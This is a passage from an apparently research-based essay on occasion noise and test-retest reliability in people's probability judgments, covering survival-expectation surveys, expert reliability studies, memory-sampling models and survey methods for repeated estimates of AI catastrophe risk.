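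- Everyone rounds by a habit that shows in their whole set of answers. If all of someone's answers are multiples of 10, for example, they round to tens.
- Any single answer may be as rounded as it could possibly be, so 50 might be a multiple of 50 and 100 a multiple of 100.

Under the habit rule, between 32% and 46% of pairs were compatible, depending on the target age. The last rule gives the 61% to 77% in the table, and it is extremely lenient. De Bresser gives the example of an answer of 100% in one survey and 55% in the other, which the rule accepts because the 100 might stand for anything from 50 up. It rejects 65% and 55%, because neither number is a multiple of a rounding unit larger than 5. The 61% to 77% is therefore the share of pairs that rounding could conceivably explain, and is little guide to the share it does explain.

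Ordinary rounding is too small to account for the noise. If people round to the nearest ten and their exact views are spread evenly across each interval, the rounding error has a standard deviation of 10/√12, or 2.9 points. Its variance is 3% to 6% of the noise variance in the table. De Bresser also found that allowing an error of 5 points either way on both answers, the most that rounding to tens could produce, reconciled a little over 40% of the pairs. Allowing 10 points reconciled 70% to 80%. Even with 20 points, more than 15% of the pairs for ages 85 and 90 could not be reconciled.

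Rounding can make noise look smaller or larger than it is. Someone whose judgment wavers between 11% and 14% will say 10% every time if they round to tens, while someone who wavers between 14% and 16% will alternate between 10% and 20%. The jumps are proportionally bigger at the low end. If an expert usually chooses among 1%, 5% and 10%, moving from 5% to 1% is a change of 1.65 log-odds, about four times as large as moving from 60% to 50%. On the Dutch 0-to-10 scale, every view below 5% would round to zero, so an expert who went from 4% to 0.4% would show no change.

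De Bresser's intervals also fit Good's view that people have a range in mind rather than an exact probability. In their 1983 review, Wallsten and Budescu related the evidence on experts' and nonexperts' probability judgments to a similar idea of vague probabilities. If people do have only a range in mind, asking them to concentrate harder will remove only part of the noise.

### Differences between people and changes within a person

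The correlations in the table combine several influences, which de Bresser separated with a statistical model. The model fits a survival curve to each person's answers, so that the chances of reaching 75, 80 and so on all follow from one underlying risk of death that rises with age. Some of the differences between people's curves come from characteristics such as health, income and sex. The model splits the remaining differences into a lasting part, which shifts a person's curve in the same direction in both years, and a part that affects only a single sitting.

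The lasting part made up about 90% of the remaining variance and correlated at 0.87 between the two surveys. The other 10% was specific to a single sitting and had almost no correlation between the surveys (0.03). If someone had really become more pessimistic between June 2011 and June 2012, both surveys should have shown it in 2012, but mostly they didn't agree. De Bresser advises researchers not to rely only on changes within a person, which are smaller and less reliable than differences between people.

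It is less certain how unreliable they are. When the model allowed for rounding, the correlation for the sitting part rose from 0.03 to 0.24. When de Bresser used a larger sample that included people with usable answers to only one of the surveys, the correlation was 0.44 without allowing for rounding and 0.60 when allowing for it. All of these are below the corresponding correlations for the lasting part, which ranged from 0.78 to 0.87, so the ranking seems to hold even though the figure of 0.03 seems unreliable.

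A more serious problem is that the two surveys were not the same instrument. One offered 101 possible answers and the other 11. The Pension Barometer asked only one question about health beforehand, while the DNB survey asked about height, weight, smoking, drinking, visits to the doctor and sick leave before it came to survival. Average answers for ages 75 and 80 were within 3 points of each other, but for ages 85 and 90 they were about 10 points higher in the DNB survey. Chance errors would have cancelled out in averages over hundreds of people, so that gap is an effect of the questionnaires and not occasion noise. (Both surveys at least asked about living to an age. De Bresser cites research in which people asked about dying *by* an age implied shorter lives.)

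A difference in format that shifted everyone's answers equally would not lower the correlations between the surveys, but one that affected some people more than others would. The model gives a rough idea of how much. Its estimates of the lasting part exclude most of the noise but still correlate at only 0.87 between the surveys, as we would expect if each survey measured something slightly different in the same person. Dividing the correlations in the table by 0.87 gives reliabilities of about 0.6 to 0.8 for an answer in either survey and lowers the noise SD to between 10 and 15 points. This adjustment is crude, because the 0.87 refers to curves and the correlations refer to single answers, but the results are probably nearer to what de Bresser would have found by giving people the same survey twice.

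People with more education gave less noisy answers, with errors around their fitted curves 14% to 22% smaller in the highest education group than in the lowest. The share of compatible answers was flat among respondents up to age 68 and then fell sharply. The older target ages look worse in the table mostly because older people answered those questions.

Single answers about people's own attitudes are about as unsteady, so the Dutch results are not unusual for one survey question. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Same Person, Different Advice*, analysed public data from two retests of how much financial risk people say they are willing to take. Over two years, 3,712 Americans' answers on a four-level question correlated at 0.47, and 41% chose a different level. Over six months, 109 people's answers on a 0-to-10 scale correlated at 0.54, and 34% moved by two points or more. These answers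 are not probabilities, and the two-year gap included the 2008 financial crisis, so some of the changes in attitude were real.

### Experts

The best-known review of professionals, Ashton (2000), covers only judgments similar to those they make in their daily work. Most of the research concerned medicine and psychology, meteorology, human resources, and business. The average retest reliability was 0.78 across fields and 0.73 for medicine and psychology, according to Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013) in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*. Kaufmann, in *Flesh on the bones*, splits the 0.73 into 0.76 for medical doctors and 0.70 for clinical psychologists, and gives 0.93 for meteorologists forecasting hail.

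Zhu, Tomassetti and colleagues (2021), in *A test-retest reliability generalization meta-analysis of judgments via the policy-capturing technique*, found the same average of 0.78 in a different set of studies. In policy capturing, people judge many short descriptions that vary in a few features, and the researcher works out how much weight they give to each feature. Only 164 of 955 such studies reported a retest reliability. Researchers may be less likely to report a low figure, so 0.78 could be too high. Ashton called our knowledge of retest reliability among professionals "quite meager".

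Most of these judgments were ratings or choices, but in at least one study experts gave probabilities. In 1989 Levi asked nine nuclear medicine physicians for the probability that a patient had significant coronary artery disease. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, the study used 280 cases, 60 of them repeated, each described by five pieces of information, and the physicians' retest correlations ran from 0.73 to 0.93. Their probabilities correlated at 0.47 with the results of coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the arteries. Correcting for noise would raise that to between 0.49 and 0.55, depending on which physician's reliability we use, so inconsistency was only a minor reason the correlation fell far short of perfect.

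A reliability of 0.93 allows a validity of up to 0.96, but the actual validity can be much lower. In a study that Kaufmann and colleagues include, seven meteorologists judged the probability of hail from radar scans, and their judgments correlated at 0.43 with the hail that observers recorded. If they were as consistent as Ashton's figure suggests, removing all of their noise would have raised this correlation only to about 0.45.

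Reliability can vary widely between judges, which an average doesn't show. In a study by Athanasou and Cooksey, 18 students at a technical college judged from written profiles how interested other students were in learning, and the researchers slipped 20 repeats in among the 100 profiles. Kaufmann notes that the judges' reliabilities ranged from 0.20 to 0.99. With only 20 repeats, chance must explain some of that range, but hardly all of it.

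These expert figures don't show that experts are steadier than the Dutch respondents, because the two sets of correlations compare different things. A physician's retest correlation compares many patients, some plainly ill and others plainly healthy, so it is easy to put them in roughly the same order twice. The Dutch correlations compare many people's answers to one question. If Levi had chosen a single borderline patient and compared the nine physicians with each other, the correlation could have been far lower with the same noise. An AI catastrophe estimate is normally one answer to one question, so it is more like the Dutch case.

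Average reliability in Ashton's review also differed between repeats within the same session and repeats a few days to several months later. Repeating a question in the same session cannot show that all of a person's answers run high that day, the sort of shift Curley and Golden found to be common.

### How far this carries over to AI catastrophe

None of these studies asked experts twice about a rare event that is decades away and has never happened. The Dutch survey comes closest in time horizon. Men aged 25 to 63 estimated their chance of reaching 75, which was 50 years away for the youngest, and their answers on the two occasions correlated at 0.66. Answers were less consistent among people in their seventies who estimated their chance of reaching 90. I see no sign in these data that people's answers become less consistent when they look further ahead.

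The effect of rarity on this noise is harder to judge, because the average Dutch answers lay between 26% and 68%, while many AI catastrophe estimates are a few percent or less. We can't carry over noise of 10 or 15 percentage points to a settled judgment of 2%, since an answer can't fall more than 2 points below that. We can at least carry over noise measured in log-odds, which for the Dutch respondents was between about 0.45 and 0.7 after the correction for the two formats. Around a settled judgment of 2%, typical answers would then run from 1.3% to 3.1% with noise of 0.45, and from 1% to 4% with noise of 0.7.

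This assumes that people distinguish 1% from 2% about as well as they distinguish 50% from 67%, which is the same distance in log-odds. I doubt they do. Most people have plenty of experience with events that happen about half the time, but very little that would teach them to tell 1% from 2%. The habit of answering in round numbers makes the problem worse, because there are few round numbers among small probabilities and they are far apart in log-odds.

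The lack of precedent probably also makes estimates of AI catastrophe less reliable. Hail forecasters, who work from standard radar measurements and soon find out whether it hailed, have the highest reliability of any group here. Clinical psychologists, whose evidence is looser, have the lowest of the professional averages. This comparison uses very few numbers, and the hail forecasters' reliability may be higher just because their cases were more varied. Still, people estimating their own survival can think of their parents' ages and their last visit to the doctor, while people estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe have to decide which considerations count before weighing them, and may not choose the same ones next month.

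There are also reasons to expect less noise. AI researchers are highly educated, and in the Netherlands, more educated people gave steadier answers. Some researchers have also stated a number so often that they would repeat it whenever asked, though that consistency comes from memory.

A reasonable starting guess for the noise in a fresh estimate is an SD of 0.45 to 0.7 log-odds, though this is more likely to be too low than too high. Retest correlations could still be fairly high with this much noise, because AI experts disagree so widely. If their settled judgments have an SD of 1.5 log-odds, noise of 0.45 gives a reliability of 0.92 and noise of 0.7 gives 0.82. Noise of 1.3, nearly twice the top of the range, would lower reliability to 0.57. We can learn which of these noise levels is closest only by retesting people on AI questions.

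## Why does the same person give different probabilities?

There are three main explanations of occasion noise. A person might hold a fixed belief and report it with random error. They might work out a new number each time from a few remembered or imagined cases, which differ between occasions. Or they might have no belief until somebody asks, and then build an answer from whatever comes to mind. A retest correlation of 0.6 is compatible with all three. Which explanation is correct affects what a person's average answer represents and whether noise pushes small probabilities upwards.

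### A fixed belief reported with error

Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, examined why people seemed underconfident in some research and overconfident in other research. Researchers who found underconfidence had averaged people's answers for events of known objective probability, and the averages were too close to 50%. Those who found overconfidence had taken all the answers of, say, 90% and counted how many of those events happened, which was fewer than 90%. Erev and colleagues reanalysed three studies and got both results from the same data. They then reproduced both with a model in which random error disturbs people's true judgments.

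Suppose a forecaster judges 2,000 events, with 400 at each true probability of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The forecaster always believes the right probability but sometimes misreports it. One time in four the answer slips a step too high, such as 50% instead of 30%, and one time in four it slips a step too low. A slip that would take the answer below 10% or above 90% leaves it unchanged.

The forecaster has perfect beliefs but still looks underconfident when we group events by their true chance. For the 400 events with a 90% chance, the forecaster answers 90% to 300 and 70% to the other 100, so the average answer is 85%. Grouping events by the answer given makes the same forecaster look overconfident. Of the 400 events given an answer of 90%, 300 have a 90% chance and 100 have a 70% chance, so about 340 of them, or 85%, happen.

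The same thing happens with low probabilities. Events with a 10% chance get an average answer of 15%, so the forecaster seems to exaggerate small risks. But 15% of the events given a 10% answer happen, so the forecaster also seems to underrate them. Marchiori, Di Guida and Erev point out in *Noisy retrieval models of over- and undersensitivity to rare events* that these patterns imply opposite errors about rare events, and argue that different sources of error can produce both.

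When this forecaster says 90%, a reader should treat it as 85%. Telling the forecaster to give more cautious answers would still be a mistake, because the average answer for those events is already too low.

*The Effects of Averaging Subjective Probability Estimates Between and Within Judges* (Ariely, Au and colleagues, 2000) describes a general version of the model, in which an answer depends on the person's underlying confidence and on random error. The error can enter when they search their memory and again when they turn the result into a number. Confidence and error needn't combine by simple addition.

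Harvey (1997) objected that people who explain overconfidence as random error use the word for something quite different from what psychologists had set out to explain. The word does cover more than one pattern, and Ariely and colleagues distinguish answers that are too extreme in both directions from a general tendency to overestimate how likely statements are to be true. Random error around accurate beliefs readily produces the first pattern but not the second, which shifts answers in one direction across the whole scale. Ariely and colleagues also leave open whether error causes all of the apparent overconfidence or only adds to it.

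If error is an important cause of apparent overconfidence, forecasters who give more consistent probabilities should look less overconfident. Weather forecasters fit that prediction. Ariely and colleagues note that American forecasters' rain probabilities come close to the observed frequencies, and hail forecasters had the highest retest reliability of the professionals in Ashton's review. But frequent practice with quick feedback could explain both findings.

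### Counting cases from memory

Costello and Watts (2014), in *Surprisingly Rational*, proposed a specific source of error. To judge how often it rains, a person looks through remembered days and counts the rainy ones. Each time they check a day, there is a small probability d that they misread it, taking a rainy day for a dry one or a dry day for a rainy one. If the true share of rainy days in memory is p, the person correctly counts a share (1 − d)p and wrongly adds a share d(1 − p). The average answer is therefore

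(1 − d)p + d(1 − p) = (1 − 2d)p + d

If the person's memory or imagination, read without error, would give a catastrophe a probability of 1%, and d is 0.05, their average answer is 5.9%. Correctly counted catastrophes contribute 0.95 percentage points. The person also misreads one in twenty of the other 99% of cases as catastrophes, which adds 4.95 points.

| Probability without misreading | Average answer, d = 0.01 | Average answer, d = 0.05 | Average answer, d = 0.25 |
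|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 5.1% | 25% |
| 1% | 2.0% | 5.9% | 25.5% |
| 10% | 10.8% | 14% | 30% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Misreadings raise small probabilities because there are many more non-catastrophes to misread than catastrophes. At 50%, the two kinds of mistake cancel. Misreadings also raise small probabilities far more than constant noise in log-odds does, since noise of 0.61 raised an average of 1% only to about 1.2%. With d at 0.05, if two people's underlying probabilities differed tenfold, at 0.1% and 1%, their average answers would differ by only 0.8 percentage points.

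Asking again wouldn't reveal this bias, because the person's answers would simply vary around 5.9%.

To test the model, Costello and Watts asked people about the weather in Ireland. In the first experiment, 83 people gave probabilities for each event in pairs such as "cloudy" and "cold", for both together, and for at least one of the two. By the laws of probability, the sum of the first two answers minus the sum of the last two should equal zero. The model also predicts an average of zero, because each answer contains one d, and two are added while two are subtracted. The average was 0.7 on a 100-point scale. Yet in 49% of cases the same people rated a combination such as "cloudy and cold" as more likely than one of its parts, which the laws of probability rule out.

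A second experiment, with 66 students, tested sums of their probability estimates. The probability of "cold and windy", plus that of "cold and not windy", minus that of "cold", should be zero, but the model predicts that the estimates will give an average of d. Four sums of this type averaged between 22.5 and 26.5 percentage points. Two other sums, for which the model predicts an average of 2d, averaged 49 and 53. These results fit the model if d is about 0.25.

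In the second experiment, the sums that should have averaged zero fit the prediction less closely. One averaged −3.9 and another 3.8, though together they averaged almost exactly zero. Later versions of the model allow more misreading for combined events than for single ones, which would explain small departures from zero like these.

More seriously, someone who answers 50% to everything would also produce leftover sums, as *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* points out. For "cold", the sum would be 50 + 50 − 50 = 50. Such a person has no occasion noise, so the sums alone show only that answers are too close to the middle. Costello and Watts found that people with higher values of d made more errors about combined events (correlation 0.57), but they calculated d from the sums, not from repeated answers. *Variance and accuracy in probability estimation from samples*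 (2020), a doctoral thesis at University College Dublin, studied the variation more directly in four experiments. People's answers varied enough to account for the errors about combined events, and the amount of variation reliably predicted them.

### Imagining a few cases

Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, explained the same pull towards the middle without any misreading. In their model, a person recalls or imagines a small number of cases, N, and counts the number S in which the event happens. The simple estimate S/N would be reckless with so few cases. Someone who pictures one throw at a coconut and sees the coconut fall shouldn't conclude that it always falls. The person therefore adds a constant β to the count on each side and answers

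(S + β)/(N + 2β)

With β = 1 and one successful throw, the answer is 67% instead of 100%. Adding the constant is a form of Bayesian inference, in which a person starts with a general expectation about how probabilities are distributed and adjusts it using the cases. Zhu and colleagues regard the resulting pull toward 50% as a sensible precaution, because it makes answers more accurate on average when that expectation is roughly right.

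The average answer is again (1 − 2d)p + d, but d is now β/(N + 2β). The two models therefore predict the same average answers to simple questions, even though the pull toward 0.5 comes from faulty memory in one and caution in the other. Their predictions can differ for conditional questions, such as the chance of rain given that it is cold.

Zhu and colleagues estimated β from the words people use for probabilities in everyday English and got 0.27. With that value and five imagined cases, d is about 0.05, close to the value in our example. Suppose the underlying probability of catastrophe is 1%. About 95% of the time, none of the five cases contains a catastrophe and the person answers 4.9%. Otherwise, almost always, exactly one does and the answer jumps to 23%. The average answer is 5.8%, which the person would never give. Someone asked on three occasions would most likely say 4.9% each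 time and look perfectly reliable.

Real answers aren't confined to a few possible values like this, so people must add some further error when they report them. Five cases are also far too few to distinguish 1% from 0.1%. Zhu and colleagues mention that Jacob Bernoulli thought it would take more than 25,000 samples to be practically certain of a probability to within two percentage points.

### Why answers vary most near 50%

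The two models predict different amounts of variation in repeated answers. If a person draws N cases at random and reports the share in which the event happens, the variance of their answers is p(1 − p)/N, which is largest at 50%. Misreading changes the probability of counting a case as a hit, so the average and the variance change together, and the same curve still relates them. In the Bayesian sampler, the person adjusts the share after counting. Someone who always counted zero hits would always answer d, and someone who always counted N hits would always answer 1 − d, so the variance reaches zero at those averages rather than at 0% and 100%.

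*A unified explanation of variability and bias in human probability judgments* (Sundh, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) tested this with four data sets in which people answered every question three times. Three were about English weather, and the fourth was about one-off future events, such as an early UK general election. In all four, answers varied most near 50%, and the curves narrowed as the Bayesian sampler predicts. The fitted values implied that people used only about three to seven cases per answer, with d between 0.04 and 0.08. In the fitted curves, the noise SD at 50% was between 17 and 26 percentage points, more than in the Dutch survival surveys.

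The evidence for the Bayesian adjustment comes mostly from group-level results. Only 76 of the 323 participants individually showed a statistically significant effect. Sundh and colleagues had expected this, because three answers per question give a poor estimate of one person's variance. Most participants were students at one British university. The method also couldn't rule out misreading as an additional source of bias.

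A peak in variation at 50% also doesn't rule out a fixed belief with random error, since random error of constant size in log-odds produces the same peak. Sundh and colleagues acknowledge that log-odds models can produce even the narrowing they found, if the noise is above roughly 0.8 log-odds. *Probability Distortions Reflect Boundary Repulsions* (Bedi, 2025) instead attributes both the bias and the smaller variation near 0% and 100% to noisy judgments running into the ends of the scale.

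Sampling and constant log-odds noise are much easier to tell apart at small probabilities. The table compares log-odds noise of 0.61 with plain sampling of 12 cases, chosen to give the same noise at 50%.

| Underlying probability | Noise SD from constant log-odds error | Noise SD from sampling 12 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14 points | 14 points |
| 10% | 6 points | 9 points |
| 1% | 0.8 points | 3 points |

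At 1%, the two explanations' predictions differ almost fourfold. Questions about the weather or the next election mostly involve much larger probabilities, so they are poorly suited to detecting this difference.

*Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* reports a similar test of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of LLaMA-2, all now several generations old. Each model answered the same questions five times. Its answers varied most when they were near 50%, and combining them in sums like those in the Irish weather experiments left similar remainders. Larger models' answers varied less. None of these models remembers days of rain as a person does, so the pattern is only weak evidence that people's noise comes from that kind of memory.

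### Do these models hold at 1%?

None of these experiments tested the formula for average answers when the underlying probability was known to be 1%. Such a test would be hard because the underlying probability is in the person's head and researchers see only the answers. In the laboratory, they could show people a long series of events in which one in a hundred is of a certain type and then ask how common that type was, but no such series exists for AI catastrophes.

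We can at least set an upper limit on d. Because p can't be below zero, the average answer can't be below d. Someone who says 0.5% every time has a d of at most 0.005 for that question, a tenth of the value in our example. The Bayesian sampler has the same minimum, and for the future events that Sundh and colleagues studied, it was about 4%. Many AI catastrophe estimates are below 4%, so the people who give them must either have a much smaller d than the students did or reach their answers in some other way.

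Experts probably do reach their estimates in another way. Costello and Watts were describing a fast, automatic sense of how common things are, which conscious reasoning only occasionally overrides. One participant in an earlier experiment knew that betting on a single event was always right, but still felt drawn to the combination of events. An expert who spends an hour on the chance of an AI catastrophe is mostly using slower, conscious reasoning. The expert also can't recall an AI catastrophe, because none has happened. They could imagine one, but Sundh and colleagues find it odd to suppose that people misread their own simulations the way they might misremember a day's weather.

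It would therefore be wrong to correct a published 5.9% down to 1%. The formula is more useful as a warning about quick answers from people who have never considered the question, since a few of them might say 5% only because they can't rule the event out. Knowing that an event is rare may not remove the pull towards 50%. *Investigating the symmetry of human probability judgment biases*, by Tee, Sundh and Chater, reports two experiments in which the events were unevenly spread between likely and unlikely, and the pull remained close to symmetric around 50%.

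### Answers built on the spot

Both sampling models assume that a stable probability underlies the answers. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse questioned whether many people hold such stable opinions. He studied Americans who had answered the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, only about thirteen people in twenty took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the ten expected by chance.

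Answers to one question, whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, agreed about as well four years apart as two years apart. If people had gradually changed their minds, the longer gap should have produced less agreement. Converse concluded that a minority had firm opinions and the rest gave more or less random answers, which he called "non-attitudes".

Christopher Achen replied in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975) that the same data fit a population in which nearly everyone has a stable opinion. Suppose the retest correlation is 0.4 over both two and four years. That could mean that 40% of people have fixed opinions and the rest answer at random, or that everyone has a fixed opinion but reports it with a reliability of 0.4. Both would give a correlation of 0.4 over any gap. When Achen corrected for measurement error, opinions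 were very stable. He also found that the amount of error had little to do with people's education or interest in politics, so he blamed vague questions more than ignorant respondents.

The correlation can't show whether Converse or Achen was right, but the individual changes might. Many people should give identical answers every time, while others vary widely, if Converse was right, whereas most people should move by moderate amounts if Achen was. In the Dutch survival surveys, better-educated people gave steadier answers, but only modestly steadier, which offers a little support to both.

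In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992), John Zaller and Stanley Feldman argued that most people hold many considerations that point in different directions, rather than a single opinion or none. A question brings a few of these to mind, partly by chance and partly because of what the person has recently seen or thought about, and the answer averages them. They analysed a survey that asked people what had gone through their minds as they answered, and found that those who mentioned conflicting considerations were less likely to give the same answer later.

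Suppose an expert estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe knows of six relevant considerations. Three would each suggest 20% if taken alone, and the other three would each suggest 1%. If two come to mind at random and the expert averages them in log-odds, the answer is 20% a fifth of the time, 1% a fifth of the time, and 4.8% otherwise. The noise SD is 1.0 log-odds. If four come to mind instead, the possible answers are 10%, 4.8% and 2.2%, and the noise SD falls to 0.5. In this example, longer thought makes the answers more consistent even though the expert has no single underlying belief to discover.

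Achen's statistics can't exclude this. As long as the pool of considerations stays the same, each expert's average answer does too, and opinions will look highly stable in a measurement-error model. The model counts day-to-day variation as error, even if it consists of the expert's real thoughts.

In practice, building an answer and sampling one aren't sharply distinct. Zhu and colleagues describe how a question's wording can change which cases people think of. For example, people give different probabilities that someone is "a lawyer" and that someone is "a tax, corporate, patent, or other type of lawyer", although both descriptions cover the same people. Question order also matters. Sundh and colleagues cite research in which the share of people who called Bill Clinton or Al Gore honest depended on which man the survey asked about first. Sampling models that draw fresh, unrelated cases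 for every question can't explain this order effect.

### A range instead of a point

A person might also have a stable belief that isn't a single number. Many philosophers and statisticians think that when evidence is thin or conflicting, it can be rational to have a range of probabilities, as Good did. The statistician Peter Walley connected such ranges to betting. Take a ticket that pays $100 if an event happens. The lower end of the range is the most a person would pay for the ticket, and the upper end is the least for which they would sell one. If an expert's range for AI catastrophe runs from 2% to 20%, the expert would buy for up to $2 and sell for $20 or more, but do neither in between. (A bet on human extinction couldn't pay out, so the prices are only a way of describing the belief.)

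If the expert answers a survey by picking a number from this range, with every pick equally likely on the log-odds scale, the noise SD is 0.72, about what we would expect in a fresh estimate. Yet the expert's belief hasn't changed, and every number in the range is an equally correct report of it.

Opponents of this view ask what the expert should do when the break-even probability for a decision falls inside the range, as it might when deciding whether to pay $10 for the ticket. They say that either choice commits the expert to a more precise belief. Defenders answer that an arbitrary choice doesn't reveal a precise belief, just as choosing between two equally good restaurants doesn't reveal a preference. The ends of the range are also hard to pin down, because someone who says 2% to 20% this week might say 1% to 15% the next. This dispute is mostly about what is rational to believe, and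 people could have ranges whether or not they should.

### What the average answer represents

A person has a settled judgment under all of these explanations, because it is only an average of the answers they might give. What that average represents depends on how they produce the answers.

If the person has a fixed belief and reports it with error, the settled judgment is an estimate of that belief, though it may not be exact. The forecaster in the first example believed 90% but averaged 85%, because errors at the top of the scale could only lower the reported probability.

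If a person estimates a probability by counting cases from memory or imagination, their settled judgment combines an underlying probability with a pull towards 50%. For someone whose settled judgment is 5.9%, the cases they can recall or imagine may imply a probability of 1%. It isn't obvious which figure is their belief. They would defend about 5.9% if questioned, because they usually arrive at that figure, but 1% better summarises what they know.

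If the person builds answers on the spot, the settled judgment reflects their considerations and how easily each comes to mind. The answers of the expert with six considerations average 4.8% on the log-odds scale, but the expert might never have thought of that number before the survey. If the person has a range, the settled judgment is the average of somewhat arbitrary picks from it. Two people with the same range could have different settled judgments because one habitually picks numbers near the top.

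Test-retest reliability is calculated the same way whatever makes a person's answers vary, but if experts have no fixed belief about the probability of catastrophe, it is harder to say that a survey measures what they believe.

### How to test this with AI questions

Researchers could start by asking the same people several times about events with very different probabilities, including an AI catastrophe. If people estimate by sampling a dozen cases, their answers about events with a probability around 1% should vary much more than if their errors have a constant typical size in log-odds, and much of that variation would come from occasional large jumps. Rounding would obscure this difference, so the form should accept answers like 0.3%.

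Splitting the question into parts would test the pull towards 50%. Suppose a survey divides AI catastrophe into five routes that can't overlap and asks for the probability of each, and on another occasion for the total. By Costello and Watts's formula, the five answers should add up to more than the total by 4d on average, or 20 points if d is 0.05. A fixed belief with symmetrical error in percentage points would produce no excess. If people build their answers on the spot, the excess should be large if the list reminds them of dangers they had forgotten and small if it names only those they would have thought of anyway.

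Asking people for the probability of *no* catastrophe as well helps to separate misreading from construction. Under both sampling models, the two answers should add up to 100% on average, because the upward bias in one cancels the downward bias in the other. The sum may differ from 100% if the two questions bring different reasons to mind. For example, people may think about regulation and technical progress when asked how humanity gets through the century safely, but not when asked about extinction.

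The most direct evidence would come from asking people to write down their reasons each time they give a probability. If an expert's answer rises from 3% to 12% and the reasons change from "companies will fix problems as they appear" to "nobody knows how to control such systems", the expert probably built the answer from what came to mind. If the reasons stay the same, it is more plausible that the expert has a fixed belief and reports it with some error, or picks a number from a range. To check for a range, the survey could also ask for the lowest and highest probabilities the expert would accept. If the range stayed the same while the answer changed within it, that would support the range explanation. People can invent reasons after choosing a number, so researchers should ask some of them for reasons before the number and others after it.

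The right explanation may differ between groups. *Are the high risk estimates of AI extinction merely an anchoring bias artifact?*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses a public survey in which answers changed greatly depending on whether people gave percentages or odds. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, writing in a personal capacity, said the size of the effect had surprised the researchers. The employee thought the format had probably affected the experts in the institute's forecasting tournament less, because most of them already had considered views. We would expect a large format effect if members of the public were making up a number when asked. The suggestion about experts is plausible, but it is an opinion, and an expert who has considered the arguments for years may still not have settled on a number.

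## How can a change of mind be told apart from noise?

If a survey asks AI experts for the probability of catastrophe in January and again in July, and the two sets of answers correlate at 0.6, the experts' views may have stayed the same while their answers were noisy. Or their answers may have been precise, and six months of news made some of them more worried and others less. Rudinger and Rietz (1993) use the same figure as an example in *Und mal wieder*, where a retest correlation of 0.60 can mean either high reliability and lower stability or lower reliability and high stability.

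Stability is the correlation between people's settled judgments on the two occasions. These can differ if people have learned something in between. If reliability is the same on both occasions and the noise is independent, then

retest correlation = reliability × stability

A test-retest correlation of 0.6 is consistent with a reliability of 1 and a stability of 0.6, a reliability of 0.6 and a stability of 1, or a value of about 0.77 for both. Surveying more experts doesn't separate the two, because there is still only one equation for two unknowns.

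A retest correlation can greatly understate a test's reliability. Valera's *Two Path Analytic Models of Test-Retest Reliability* describes 74 adults who took a knowledge test before a three-day family planning course, right after it, and six months later. Scores before and after the course correlated at only 0.59, but the reliability estimated from all three tests was 0.98. The test evidently measured knowledge well, and the course had taught some people much more than others.

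### How long to wait before asking again

A short gap between estimates leaves little time for news, but people may remember their first answer. *Memory Effects in Online Panel Surveys* (Rettig and Struminskaya, 2023) cites a Dutch experiment by van Meurs and Saris in which about 70% of people could repeat their answer after nine minutes and about 40% after two weeks.

People may repeat an answer because they remember it or because their opinion is steady. To estimate the role of memory, researchers ask people whether they remember their earlier answer and then ask them to reproduce it. The difference in accuracy between those who say yes and those who say no is a rough measure of memory. Schwarz, Revilla and Weber (2020), in *Memory Effects in Repeated Survey Questions*, did this about 20 minutes and 127 questions after the original question. They found that 60% of respondents reproduced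 their answer, and they attributed 17% of those successes to memory. Neither longer gaps within the survey nor a one-minute grammar task added to disrupt memory made a difference.

After four months, people remember few of their survey answers. Rettig and Struminskaya asked 3,809 members of a German panel to reproduce answers they had given on 11-point scales. People claimed to remember in 31% of cases and reproduced the answer correctly in 34% of those, compared with 27% of the cases where they said they didn't remember. Answers at the end of a scale were somewhat easier to recall, which matters here because many people answer the catastrophe question with 0% or 1%. The survey questions were about environmental awareness, for which few people have a personal number, whereas an AI researcher with a well-known estimate will remember it for years.

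Most people can forget an answer in four months, but an AI expert can also learn a great deal in that time. A two-week gap would exclude most of that new information, but experts would often still remember their first answer. No single gap reliably avoids both problems, so we need either several different gaps or more than two answers.

### Three waves

In 1969 the sociologist David Heise showed that a third wave of answers makes it possible to separate reliability from stability. Valera's paper gives the derivation. Call the reliability R, the stability between the first two waves s, and the stability between the last two waves t. The three correlations are then

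- R × s between waves 1 and 2
- R × t between waves 2 and 3
- R × s × t between waves 1 and 3

The last of these correlations includes reliability only once, because it compares just two noisy answers, whatever happened between them. Multiplying the first two correlations and dividing by the last cancels both stabilities and leaves the reliability, R.

Suppose the correlations are 0.6 between waves 1 and 2, 0.6 between waves 2 and 3, and 0.5 between waves 1 and 3. Reliability is 0.6 × 0.6 / 0.5 = 0.72, and stability is 0.6 / 0.72 = 0.83 per interval. This calculation extrapolates the correlation back to a gap of zero. Going from one interval to two multiplies the correlation by 0.83, from 0.6 to 0.5, so going from one interval to none should divide it by 0.83, which gives 0.72.

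Treating 0.6 as the reliability would give a ceiling of 0.77 instead of 0.85. If the waves were six months apart and views shifted at a steady rate, the correlation after one month would be about 0.70, which is 0.02 below the reliability. Retesting after a month would therefore underestimate reliability only slightly, provided people had forgotten their earlier answers.

In the political surveys that Converse and Achen argued about, the same people's answers matched about as closely four years apart as two years apart. Heise's method would therefore give a stability of about 1, meaning people's opinions hardly drifted.

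The calculation depends on three assumptions:

- Reliability is the same in every wave.
- The noise in one wave has no connection with the noise in another, or with settled judgments.
- Settled judgments in wave 1 are related to those in wave 3 only through those in wave 2.

In 1970, Wiley and Wiley relaxed the assumption of equal reliability, because reliability rises when people come to disagree more. They assumed only that the noise has the same variance each time. This made little difference in Valera's family planning data, where the three reliabilities were between 0.96 and 0.98.

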